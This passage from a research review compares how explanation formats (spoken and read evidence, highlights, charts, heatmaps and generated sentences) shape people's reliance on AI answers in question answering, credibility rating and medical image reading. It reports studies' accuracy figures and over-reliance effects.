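The researchers wrote the dense summaries by hand and tried to fit the paragraph's useful content into the same 15 seconds as the sentence. For *Marco Polo*, the original sentence gave the date Netflix announced that it had cancelled the show after two seasons. The summary left out the date and added that the show had lost 200 million dollars.

Listeners did significantly worse with the summary than with the sentence. The summary's 3.2-point lead over confidence alone was not significant, according to González, Bansal and colleagues' preprint, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020). The preprint says the researchers expected the summary to beat confidence alone, but the published paper says they expected it to beat the sentence, and the results support neither prediction.

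González and colleagues blame the summary's density. They argue that hearing more facts per second takes up more of a listener's attention and leaves less for judging the answer. This is what the time-based account of working memory predicts, and the participants' comments fit it too. Among listeners who suggested improvements, 52% of those who heard the summary wanted something shorter, compared with 22% of those who heard the sentence, even though the recordings were equally long. Each percentage is based on only about 25 people.

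There are other possible reasons. The extra fact may not have helped with the question, since the size of Netflix's loss is irrelevant to the number of seasons. The voice also introduced the sentence as evidence it had found but the summary as evidence it had summarised, which may have sounded less reliable. Once the recording ended, people in both groups decided about as quickly, so there is no sign that the summary left them with more to work out. An experiment could separate these causes by adding only relevant facts and keeping the introduction the same. It could also give the summary to readers, which this experiment did not do.

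### What misled people

The same 30% or so of the questions repeatedly misled people. One of the researchers sorted these errors by cause and found that in 60–65% of cases, the evidence made a wrong answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the model answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence. Its evidence was a sentence that described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and friar but didn't mention adoption. Many people accepted this answer, although the right one is Saint William of Perth.

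Anyone who went by the confidence figure would have rejected that answer, since accepting at 37% loses about four cents on average. They would also have rejected the model's answer that *Marco Polo* had two seasons, which was correct even though the model was only 41% confident in it. In that case, the sentence about the cancellation showed that the answer was right. Evidence can help people when the confidence figure is misleading, but it can also lead them to ignore a useful figure.

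Another 30–35% of the errors came from wording shared by the question and the evidence, which misled both the model and the people checking it. In their preprint, González and colleagues attributed 3–5% of the errors to prior belief, where an answer matched something people already thought they knew.

One possible remedy is to tell people how good the explanation is. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes two scores for explanations from models that answer questions about images. One measures whether the explanation is faithful to the image, and the other whether it distinguishes the answer from alternatives. On one collection of questions, showing people the product of the two raised their accuracy by 11.1% and cut over-reliance by 15.4%, compared with showing the explanation alone. Each score by itself cut over-reliance by only about 2–4%.

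Evidence doesn't always increase over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study, found that people who saw explanations built on extracted evidence were no more likely to over-rely on wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive.

### Applying the results to a better model

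Few people would deploy a model that is wrong half the time. The published figures make it possible to estimate how the same people would do with a better one. As before, *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. When half the answers are right, the formula for yes/no accuracy becomes (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, so

*a* = 2 × accuracy − 1 + *b*.

For the spoken sentence, accuracy was 0.756 and *b* was 0.34, so *a* is about 0.85. The next table applies each group's two rates to 100 model answers, 90 of which are correct.

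| | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Correct decisions per 100 | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 76% | 40% | 75 | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Sentence, spoken | 85% | 34% | 83 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Sentence, read | 81% | 32% | 80 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Paragraph, read | 85% | 30% | 84 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 90 | 10.0 | 0 |

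The three groups in the table that received evidence accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the group that received confidence alone. With the better model, however, every group would make fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted every answer, because the groups would reject too many right answers, which would be nine times as common as wrong ones.

Whether this matters depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If a company left them out of its training data, the spoken-sentence group would pass on about 80 answers, 96% of them right, a smaller but more accurate set than the original 100. If annotators had to replace each rejected answer, the result would depend on whether they could find the right one, which González and colleagues did not test.

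With a better model, the actual acceptance rates would probably change. According to the instructions, the bonus might show as negative during the task, which suggests that workers saw a running total and could learn how often the model was wrong. They would see accepting a better model's answers pay off and hear higher confidence figures, so they would probably accept more answers, both right and wrong. To match blind acceptance, the spoken-sentence group would have to accept about 93% of right answers without accepting any more wrong ones. A better model's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

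### How the choice of questions affected the results

The researchers removed questions where the model was right but its evidence was irrelevant. For example, the model correctly named the actor who plays Oscar in *The Office*, but cited a sentence that described him only as a Cuban-American actor. Every remaining right answer had supporting evidence, so rejecting any unsupported answer was a safer rule in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use.

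For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose people accept right answers with irrelevant evidence only as often as they accept wrong answers, which is 34% of the time with the spoken sentence. If such cases made up a tenth of the right answers, the group's accuracy would fall from 75.6% to about 73%. If they made up almost three-tenths, the group would do no better than with confidence alone. González and colleagues say these cases were less common than those with suitable evidence but don't give a number, so the benefit of the sentence is probably real but somewhat overstated.

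The researchers also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place in reply to a question about a date. People can spot such errors without evidence, so removing them made the task harder for every group.

The experiment can't show how well the evidence works by itself, because it always came with a confidence figure and an article title. Part of the gain over confidence alone may have come from the title. The group given only the confidence figure heard it, so comparing that group with people who read the evidence mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of reading.

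### Highlights and written explanations beside the source

Of the people who read the paragraph and suggested improvements, 40% wanted the key facts highlighted. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights in a different task. Language models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, answered arithmetic and reading questions step by step, with coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. Sixty-three students then had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

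The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. With highlights, students recognised 84% of right answers and caught 55% of wrong ones, compared with 79% and 72% without them. Judging by the spread of the scores, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably is not.

If these rates are accurate, highlights lower overall accuracy when the model is right less than about 75% of the time and raise it when the model is right more often. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise accuracy from 78% to about 82%, but students would accept 4.5 wrong answers per hundred instead of 2.8. Nguyen and colleagues report the two rates separately because an average over equal numbers of right and wrong answers would be misleading.

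*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared human and machine explanations on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear in a short source text. Most of the answers came from BERT, an older language model, and some came from people. Each of 136 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with the source text on the screen. The researchers told all participants that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

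Some participants saw highlights on the source text, made either by people or by one of two methods that estimate each word's influence on BERT (conservative LRP and integrated gradients). Other participants read explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, which was told to explain why an answer was correct even when it was wrong. The control groups saw only the answer highlighted, a supporting extract from the source, or no explanation.

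| Highlights | Accuracy | Written explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | None | 72.5% |
| Answer only | 71.7% | Extract from the source | 67.5% |
| Chosen by people | 71.9% | Written by people | 76.7% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% | Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% | | |

None of the differences within either set was significant. The two sets used different questions, so the table can't show whether highlights work better than text. With about 15 people per group, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Across all groups, people accepted 95% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

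People rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but were nine points less accurate with them. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unconvincing highlights made people check the answers more carefully. The group with integrated gradients did take longer than the group with human highlights, but it scored hardly better than people with no highlights. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse overall, partly because the study was designed so that half the answers were wrong, which meant distrust helped.

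Explanations may have helped less here because everyone could already read the source. Of the 82 written explanations that Pafla and colleagues collected from people, 60 only copied or paraphrased it. González and colleagues' confidence-only group had no passage to consult, so a sentence of evidence gave the other groups information they would otherwise have lacked. In their preprint, González and colleagues suggest that this is why explanations worked for their task but not for judging the sentiment of a text that people could already see. An annotator who labels a short document usually has the evidence on the screen, as the SQuAD participants did. Highlights might be more useful in documents too long to read in full, but Pafla and colleagues did not test this, since their texts were no longer than 175 words.

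## Text, speech and charts in ratings of credibility

González and colleagues gave people evidence to check an answer against, but many systems offer only a verdict and some figures behind it. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) presented this kind of assessment as text, speech or charts to people rating online claims, though nobody used the ratings as training labels. People who heard the assessment rated claims correctly most often, and charts alone made no clear difference. But the system was never wrong, so we can't tell whether listeners judged the claims better or just followed the advice more.

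### One set of facts in five formats

The researchers chose 40 claims that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had assessed, ten from each quarter of a 1–100 credibility scale: not credible (1–25), somewhat not credible (26–50), somewhat credible (51–75) and credible (76–100). On the crowdwork site Prolific, 375 people each used a slider to rate four claims, one from each quarter, in random order. A control group of 80 worked without help, and the other 295 received the system's assessment.

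For each claim, the researchers set the system's values to match the reference answer. They modelled these values on the output of two credibility checkers from 2018, CredEye and DeClarE, and put them into one template. The figures below are invented.

| Fact | Text and speech | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "somewhat credible" | Not stated |
| Probability that the claim is true | 68% | Bar chart |
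| Articles for and against | 25 articles, 17 for and 8 against | Pie chart |
| Average credibility of the sources | 71% | Bar chart |

A synthetic voice read out the text version word for word. Two more groups received the charts with either the text or the speech. The content was nearly the same in every format, but people who saw only the charts had to work out for themselves that a bar at 68% meant "somewhat credible".

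Every format included the probability, which always fell in the correct quarter, so anyone who copied it onto the slider would have been right every time.

### Ratings in the right quarter

| Format | People | Ratings in the right quarter | *p*, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (control) | 80 | 34.1% | |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% | 0.32 |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% | 0.002 |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% | 0.0002 |
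| Charts and speech | 57 | 55.3% | 0.000001 |
| Speech | 58 | 55.6% | below 0.000001 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers compared each format's accuracy only with the control group's, and every format except charts alone did significantly better. The result for text is the weakest of these, meeting the paper's general threshold for multiple comparisons (0.0033) but not the stricter one in its results table (0.001).

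The paper reports no tests comparing accuracy between formats. By a rough calculation from its figures, accuracy was 17 points higher with speech than with charts, with a margin of error of about nine points. Text was 8.6 points ahead of charts and 8.4 points behind speech, but either gap could be due to chance. The true margins of error are probably wider, because each person gave four ratings.

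People who heard the assessment rated claims in the upper half of the scale significantly higher than people who saw charts did. The researchers also report that text outperformed charts, but they give no test result for that comparison. For claims in the lower half, only the group with charts and text differed significantly from the control group.

Robbemond (2023) gives the ratings for each quarter in a master's thesis of the same title. Unaided people were sceptical, rating the credible claims at 44.6 on average. Listeners rated them at 66.7 on average, with a median of 75, one point below the correct quarter. The errors in the accuracy figures therefore include many near misses.

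In every assisted group, the median rating for "somewhat not credible" claims was 25 or lower, so at least half of these ratings were too low. Many people seem to have heard or read that a claim was doubtful and set the slider below the system's number instead of copying it.

Scores for trust and usability did not differ significantly between the groups. Average trust scores ranged from 55.5 with charts to 58.4 with charts and speech. The control group scored 57.4 without seeing any assessments, so the questionnaire may have measured people's general attitude to automation more than their reaction to this system. The scores also did not reflect how differently listeners and chart readers behaved.

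### When the advice is never wrong

If a system is always right, anyone who moves towards its answer becomes more accurate, whether or not they have thought about it. The experiment can therefore measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. It also has no group that saw the verdict without the supporting figures, so the words "somewhat credible" might have worked just as well alone. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

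A simple model shows what the same pull towards the system would do if the system made mistakes. Suppose a format moves a share *f* of ratings into the system's quarter and leaves the rest as they would have been without help. Let *c* be the accuracy of people working alone, here 0.341. With a system that is always right, accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*)*c*. Speech produced an accuracy of 0.556, so *f* is about 0.33. If the system is right on only a share *p* of claims, accuracy becomes

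*fp* + (1 − *f*)*c*.

The next table applies this to a system that is wrong on a quarter of claims.

| Format | Ratings pulled to the system's answer (*f*) | Accuracy where the system is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Charts | 7% | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Text | 20% | 47% | 27% | 42% |
| Charts and text | 24% | 50% | 26% | 44% |
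| Charts and speech | 32% | 55% | 23% | 47% |
| Speech | 33% | 56% | 23% | 47% |

Listeners would still be the most accurate overall, but they would be right on only 23% of the claims the system got wrong, compared with 34% for people without help. In this model, the most persuasive format gives the highest accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than people without help, even if the format doesn't help anyone notice the system's mistakes.

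The model may overstate the harm, because people would probably reject some implausible verdicts. But the template gave them little basis for doing so. People cannot check an answer against a count of supporting articles as they could against a passage, because they cannot see what the articles say. If the system had misread the articles, the count would be wrong too.

### From the first claim to the fourth

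Across all participants, accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. The claims appeared in random order, so the later ones were no easier on average. Participants got no feedback on their ratings, so they had no direct way to learn that the system was reliable. They may have grown more willing to follow it, or better at turning its assessment into a slider position. Robbemond found that ratings moved less towards the system's in the control group and, to a degree, in the charts group, which suggests that practice with the slider explains only part of the rise.

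Robbemond and colleagues note that the change was strongest among people who disagreed most with the system at first. Chance would explain some of that, since someone whose first rating is unusually far from the system's will usually be closer on the next. Four claims are also too few to show where the rise would stop. An annotator who checks hundreds of items might follow the system far more often than these averages suggest, or might catch it in a mistake and stop following it.

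### Later experiments with wrong advice

No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison of text, speech and charts with a system that makes mistakes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compared spoken and written explanations, but only in a simulation without human participants. In the simulation, text was more efficient and voice led to better-calibrated trust, but both results depend on assumptions about how people respond.

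The closest follow-up on a similar task is a master's thesis by Yao (2026), *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. Seventy people judged 25 short news items as true or fake, first alone and then after seeing a model's advice, which was wrong on 10 items. Each person used five interfaces: no advice, the prediction alone, the prediction with highlighted words, highlights that appeared three at a time, and the same gradual highlights with a warning that the model could fail.

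When the advice was wrong, showing all the highlights at once made almost no difference to how often people ended up agreeing with it (61.4% of the time, compared with 60.7% with the prediction alone). Robbemond and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison. People switched to the wrong answer less often when the highlights appeared gradually than when they appeared all at once (22.1% of the time, compared with 32.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant in Yao's model.

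In Yao's study, people were right about 75% of the time before seeing any advice, while the model was right on only 60% of items. Following the model should therefore lower accuracy, and accuracy did fall, from 74.9% to 70.6% with the prediction alone and from 75.4% to 70.0% with the highlights. Yet people became more confident, by 5 points out of 100 with the prediction alone and 8 with the highlights.

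*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time, the same rate as in the calculation above. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. Overall accuracy still rose by about three points, to 65%, but this was below the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting all the advice.

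Mishra and colleagues call this pattern a "blind-adherence paradox", a term from earlier research. They also showed some participants two separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the separate assessments. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A count of articles that support a claim could reassure people in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

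### Why speech might persuade more than charts

The simplest explanation for the difference between charts and the other two formats is that text and speech both began with the verdict, while charts left people to infer it. Adding charts to the words made little difference. Accuracy was 49.6% for text with charts and 47.2% for text alone, and 55.3% for speech with charts and 55.6% for speech alone. The verdict cannot explain why listeners scored higher than readers, if that gap is real, because both groups received the same one. A later experiment on chest X-rays tested a combined format with a model that made mistakes.

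Listeners also have less control over the pace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction*, argue from earlier research on persuasion that this gives people less opportunity to think about a message. In their own study of restaurant recommendations, changing the content of an explanation affected people's satisfaction when they read it but not when they heard it. *Investor decision making* (2022) found that information, especially numbers, served private investors less well when they heard it than when they saw it. Robbemond and colleagues' listeners may likewise have remembered the opening verdict but not the figures that followed. If they needed only the verdict, they could ignore the rest, which would also explain why a recording of more than 50 words did not hurt their accuracy, even though a long spoken passage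 lost most of its benefit for González and colleagues' listeners.

Hearing information may also make it more believable. Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran two experiments with about 400 people each. Participants read or heard identical answers to everyday questions, half of them containing false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. They found the answers more credible when they heard them, and false information lowered credibility less in speech than in text. Utz suggests that people tend to assume what they hear in a conversation is true, and that inconsistencies are easier to find in text. But the text looked like a search result and the voice came from a smart speaker, so people may have reacted partly to the type of product. Gaiser and Utz also cite mixed earlier findings, including a study of messaging apps that found no difference between audio and text.

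In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people read a system's answers on a screen, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice could still read at their own speed, which helps to separate the effect of the voice from that of pace. They rated the answers as more accurate but did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall. In Robbemond and colleagues' study, trust scores also stayed flat while behaviour changed.

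The averages in Robbemond's thesis fit the idea that a voice makes claims sound more believable, whatever the system says about them. Listeners gave higher average ratings than readers in all four quarters, including the two where the system had called the claim doubtful. The same was true when both groups also had charts. The differences are about two to six points and could be due to chance. But because people rated claims too low overall, even a small rise across all claims could have moved some ratings into the right quarter without anyone relying more on the system.

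A new experiment could test these causes by changing one thing at a time. Adding a written verdict above the charts would show how much the missing words mattered. Showing text at the speed of speech and then removing it would test the effect of pace, and comparing a flat, mechanical voice with a natural one would test the effect of how the voice sounds. The system would also need to make errors in both directions, rating some credible claims as not credible and some claims that aren't credible as credible. If listeners follow the system more than readers do, a mistaken verdict of "not credible" should lower their ratings more than it lowers readers'. If a voice makes everything sound more believable, that verdict should lower listeners' ratings less.

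## Heatmaps and written findings on chest X-rays

Robbemond and colleagues' system was never wrong, so their experiment could not show which format helps people notice mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used a model that was wrong 30% of the time. They showed 85 doctors and medical students its suggested findings on chest X-rays, with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. No format changed overall accuracy significantly, but people caught fewer of the model's mistakes with only the written explanation than with the heatmap or both. Nobody used the participants' answers as training labels.

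### How the experiment worked

The participants ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists. They had all learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. For each X-ray, they saw some background on the patient and one suggested finding, such as "pneumonia". They marked the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present", and rated how useful any explanation was. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each condition, and the most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

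Participants completed the conditions in random order. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one format would not affect how they treated the next. In fact, the same network made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists supplied the reference answers by majority vote. The researchers excluded X-rays on which one radiologist chose "definitely present" and another chose "not present", but agreement on the rest was still only moderate, so some of the model outputs counted as errors are debatable.

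### How the model produces a heatmap and a sentence

The network divides an X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and computes 1,024 numbers for each cell. Each number measures how strongly a pattern the network has learned appears in that cell. The network pools these numbers across the grid to score each possible finding.

For the heatmaps, Kayser and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let *A*ₖ be the strength of pattern *k* in a cell, and *y* the model's score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM calculates how much *y* would change if *A*ₖ rose slightly in each cell, then averages the results over the grid to get a weight for the pattern:

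*α*ₖ = (1/49) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ.

The heat in a cell is the weighted sum of its patterns, with negative totals set to zero:

*H* = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …).

In an invented example, two patterns have weights of 0.6 and −0.3. A cell where the patterns have strengths 2 and 1 gets a heat of 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A cell with strengths 0.5 and 2 gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which is set to zero, so the cell stays uncoloured. A program then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray. Each cell covers about 2% of the image, so the heatmap can't outline anything small. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), radiologists who viewed heatmaps for a muscle disease complained of "very broad and generic" highlights.

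A heatmap gives only a partial account of the model's reasoning. The weights describe only the effect of small changes, and setting negative totals to zero hides evidence against the finding. The colour shows which areas influenced the model, but not what in those areas it responded to. A coloured patch over the lower lung might mean the model detected fluid there or responded to the edge of a medical device.

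Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison in which seven heatmap methods were all worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. But a misplaced heatmap doesn't necessarily misrepresent the model, because the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image.

The written explanation comes from a text generator that receives the same grid along with the suggested finding. It learned to imitate sentences in real radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, including its location, size and severity. The network chooses the finding before the generator writes anything. If the finding is wrong, the generator will still tend to produce the kind of sentence a radiologist would write to support it. The sentence may reflect what led the network to its suggestion, since the network and the generator use the same grid, but the training does not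 ensure this.

Some systems tie the explanation more closely to the decision. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes one that diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, if it detects at least two characteristics of the disease. Its explanation names those characteristics and outlines the area where each one appears. Clinicians can therefore see the rule behind the diagnosis, but not how the network detected each characteristic.

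### When the advice and its explanation differ in correctness

The radiologists also rated how medically correct each heatmap, each sentence and each combination of the two was, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can be poor even when the model's suggestion is right, or largely correct when the suggestion is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly suggest pneumonia and point to a cloudy area that is really there but has another cause.

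Kayser and colleagues sorted the explanations into four kinds, based on whether their rating was above or below the median and whether the advice was correct. The table gives one of their X-rays for each kind.

| Kind | Advice | Explanation | Suggested finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | The poor explanations helped people notice the error |
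| Confusing | Right | Less correct | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | People did worse than with no explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | The explanations led people to accept the error |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | Pneumonia | People were very accurate, especially with the sentence |

Suppose someone accepts a suggestion whenever its explanation looks correct and rejects it otherwise. If they judge explanations well, they will be right when the explanation is revealing or convincing, and wrong when it is misleading or confusing. The researchers therefore call revealing and convincing explanations "insightful", and misleading and confusing ones "deceptive".

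### What each format did to accuracy

When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the sentence were 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both formats, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heatmap. Across all X-rays, they agreed with the model 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Misleading sentences had the largest effect, making people 10.1 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

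The same readiness to agree helped when the model was right but its explanation was poor. In these cases, people were 6.6 points more accurate with the sentence than with the heatmap, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both.

These effects roughly cancelled out because the model was right 70% of the time. If overall accuracy was the same with the sentence alone as with both formats, the formula for yes/no labels implies that people shown only the sentence accepted about 3.1 percentage points more of the right suggestions and 7.3 points more of the wrong ones. The same changes would make accuracy with the sentence alone about two points higher if the model were right 90% of the time, and about two points lower if it were right half the time. In both cases, people would accept more of the model's errors with the sentence alone.

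When explanations were insightful, people were most accurate with the heatmap and sentence combined. The study's statistical model estimated accuracy at 76.5% with the sentence alone, and the reported differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with the heatmap alone and 84% with both. With deceptive explanations, accuracy fell by 4.9 points for heatmaps and 3.9 points for the combination, though the second drop was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). Sentences alone showed neither the gain from insightful explanations nor the drop from deceptive ones, which suggests that people paid less attention to whether a sentence was correct.

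The benefit of combining formats when explanations were insightful remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some other differences did not. The over-reliance on sentences is less certain because the researchers report its *p*-values only as below 0.05, before correction. For each format, the results on wrong advice come from about 510 judgements of the same 24 X-rays.

The comparison of insightful explanations also tested the formats partly on different images, because the radiologists rated each format separately and the same X-ray could have an insightful heatmap and a deceptive sentence. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between images, which should reduce this problem. In practice, annotators also don't know in advance which explanations are insightful, and across all X-rays the combination was not significantly better than no explanation.

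### Perceived usefulness, certainty and time

| Format | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 s |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 s |
| Sentence | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 s |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 s |

On average, people ranked heatmaps below no explanation at all. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although the two were equally accurate. In ratings given after individual X-rays, they also found sentences the most useful, even though sentences did the least to help them catch mistakes.

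People still gave higher usefulness ratings on the X-rays they got right, whichever format they saw. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated the heatmap as more useful if it was less correct, presumably because a highlighted patch in an implausible place made them doubt the suggestion. Ratings of sentences and combined explanations showed no such pattern.

Format did not significantly affect how often people chose "definitely present" over "maybe present", so the experiment provides no evidence that any format made people less unsure of their decisions. This measure only covers people who thought the finding was there, because those who chose "not present" had no way to mark that answer as uncertain.

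People took only 0.3 seconds longer when a heatmap accompanied the sentence, which was not a significant difference. Compared with no explanation, the two formats together added about seven seconds per X-ray, which would come to nearly 20 hours over 10,000 X-rays.

### Why two formats might work better than one

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) argues that highlighting part of an image and explaining an answer in words complement each other. When asked whether a meal was healthy, the model answered "no", mentioned the hot dog and highlighted it in the photograph. The study evaluated the explanations but did not test whether they helped people make better decisions.

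A sentence about an X-ray can name a feature and its location, and a heatmap lets the reader check whether the model responded to that location. If the sentence describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap covers the right shoulder, something has gone wrong. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined text and heatmaps in this way.

Alternatively, heatmaps may just have made people more suspicious. People with both formats caught more errors than people with only the sentence, but they also rejected more correct suggestions when the explanation was poor. Suspicion could explain both results, but it less easily explains the higher accuracy on insightful explanations, many of which accompanied correct suggestions. Researchers could test this by pairing sentences with heatmaps from other X-rays. The benefit should disappear if it comes from comparing the two formats.

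Showing people more formats can also confuse them more. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a model would answer questions about photographs correctly. They saw the photograph, the question and any explanations before predicting, and the model's answer afterwards. Some groups saw one type of heatmap, one saw a mixture of boxes, text and a diagram of how the objects were related, and one saw every format. Explanations improved predictions, but the improvement was significant only when the model was wrong.

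The 15 people who saw every format were no more accurate than the other groups. In interviews, participants said they were overwhelmed by the amount of information and confused when the formats conflicted. They also had less practice, completing about 56 trials each in their one-hour sessions, compared with 122 in a group that saw only one type of heatmap, partly because they had to rate every explanation.

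A conflict between explanation formats may be more useful when people have a definite suggestion to check. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study knew what the model had suggested and had only two explanations to compare. Those in Alipour and colleagues' study had to use several explanations to predict whether an answer they couldn't see would be right.

In other experiments, most of the benefit seems to have come from the words. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for a model that recognises emotions in faces. The text listed muscle movements, such as "inner brow raised", and the pictures outlined the same parts of the face. The 280 participants, 40 per group, tried to guess which emotion the model would name. Those who saw text, with or without pictures, guessed significantly better than those who saw no explanation,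 while pictures alone gave no significant benefit.

Text and pictures together significantly outperformed pictures alone and the control group. The researchers conclude that the combination works best, but they report no significant advantage over text alone. They acknowledge that the formats also differed in content, since the text described a movement while the outline only marked a place. Robbemond and colleagues likewise found that adding charts to text or speech made little difference.

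The type of picture may matter as well. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 doctors and medical students to rate explanations of diagnoses from X-rays. On a five-point scale, a written report scored 3.88 for practical use when it came with a box around the affected area, and 2.88 when it came with a heatmap. The report alone scored 3.36, so adding a heatmap lowered its rating. For each format, the participants also diagnosed one X-ray with right advice and one with wrong advice. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Because it used so few X-rays, the study is better evidence about preferences than about accuracy.

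### Persuasive text and conflicting results for heatmaps

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found similar over-reliance on text with a newer model and many more people. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Everyone who received advice saw a prediction and a confidence figure. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows by how many points each type of advice changed people's accuracy.

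| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were. By these numbers, written explanations give higher overall accuracy than the prediction and confidence figure when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. They did not test text and heatmaps together.

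Heatmaps did not protect the public from wrong advice, but they seem to have helped specialists. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI and heatmaps. When the advice was deliberately wrong, the radiologists followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps. With heatmaps, they followed it 17.8% of the time, or in 32 of 180 readings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The same radiologists read the mammograms in all three conditions, so memory may account for some of the drop.

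*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays when they saw heatmaps than when they saw only the AI's prediction. They were better both at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones.

Expertise could explain why specialists benefited but the public didn't. A radiologist can tell whether a highlighted area contains anything suspicious, much as Ghai and colleagues' more knowledgeable annotators seemed able to spot a bar that was too long. But medical training alone may not be enough. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations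 did not help them recognise the bias.

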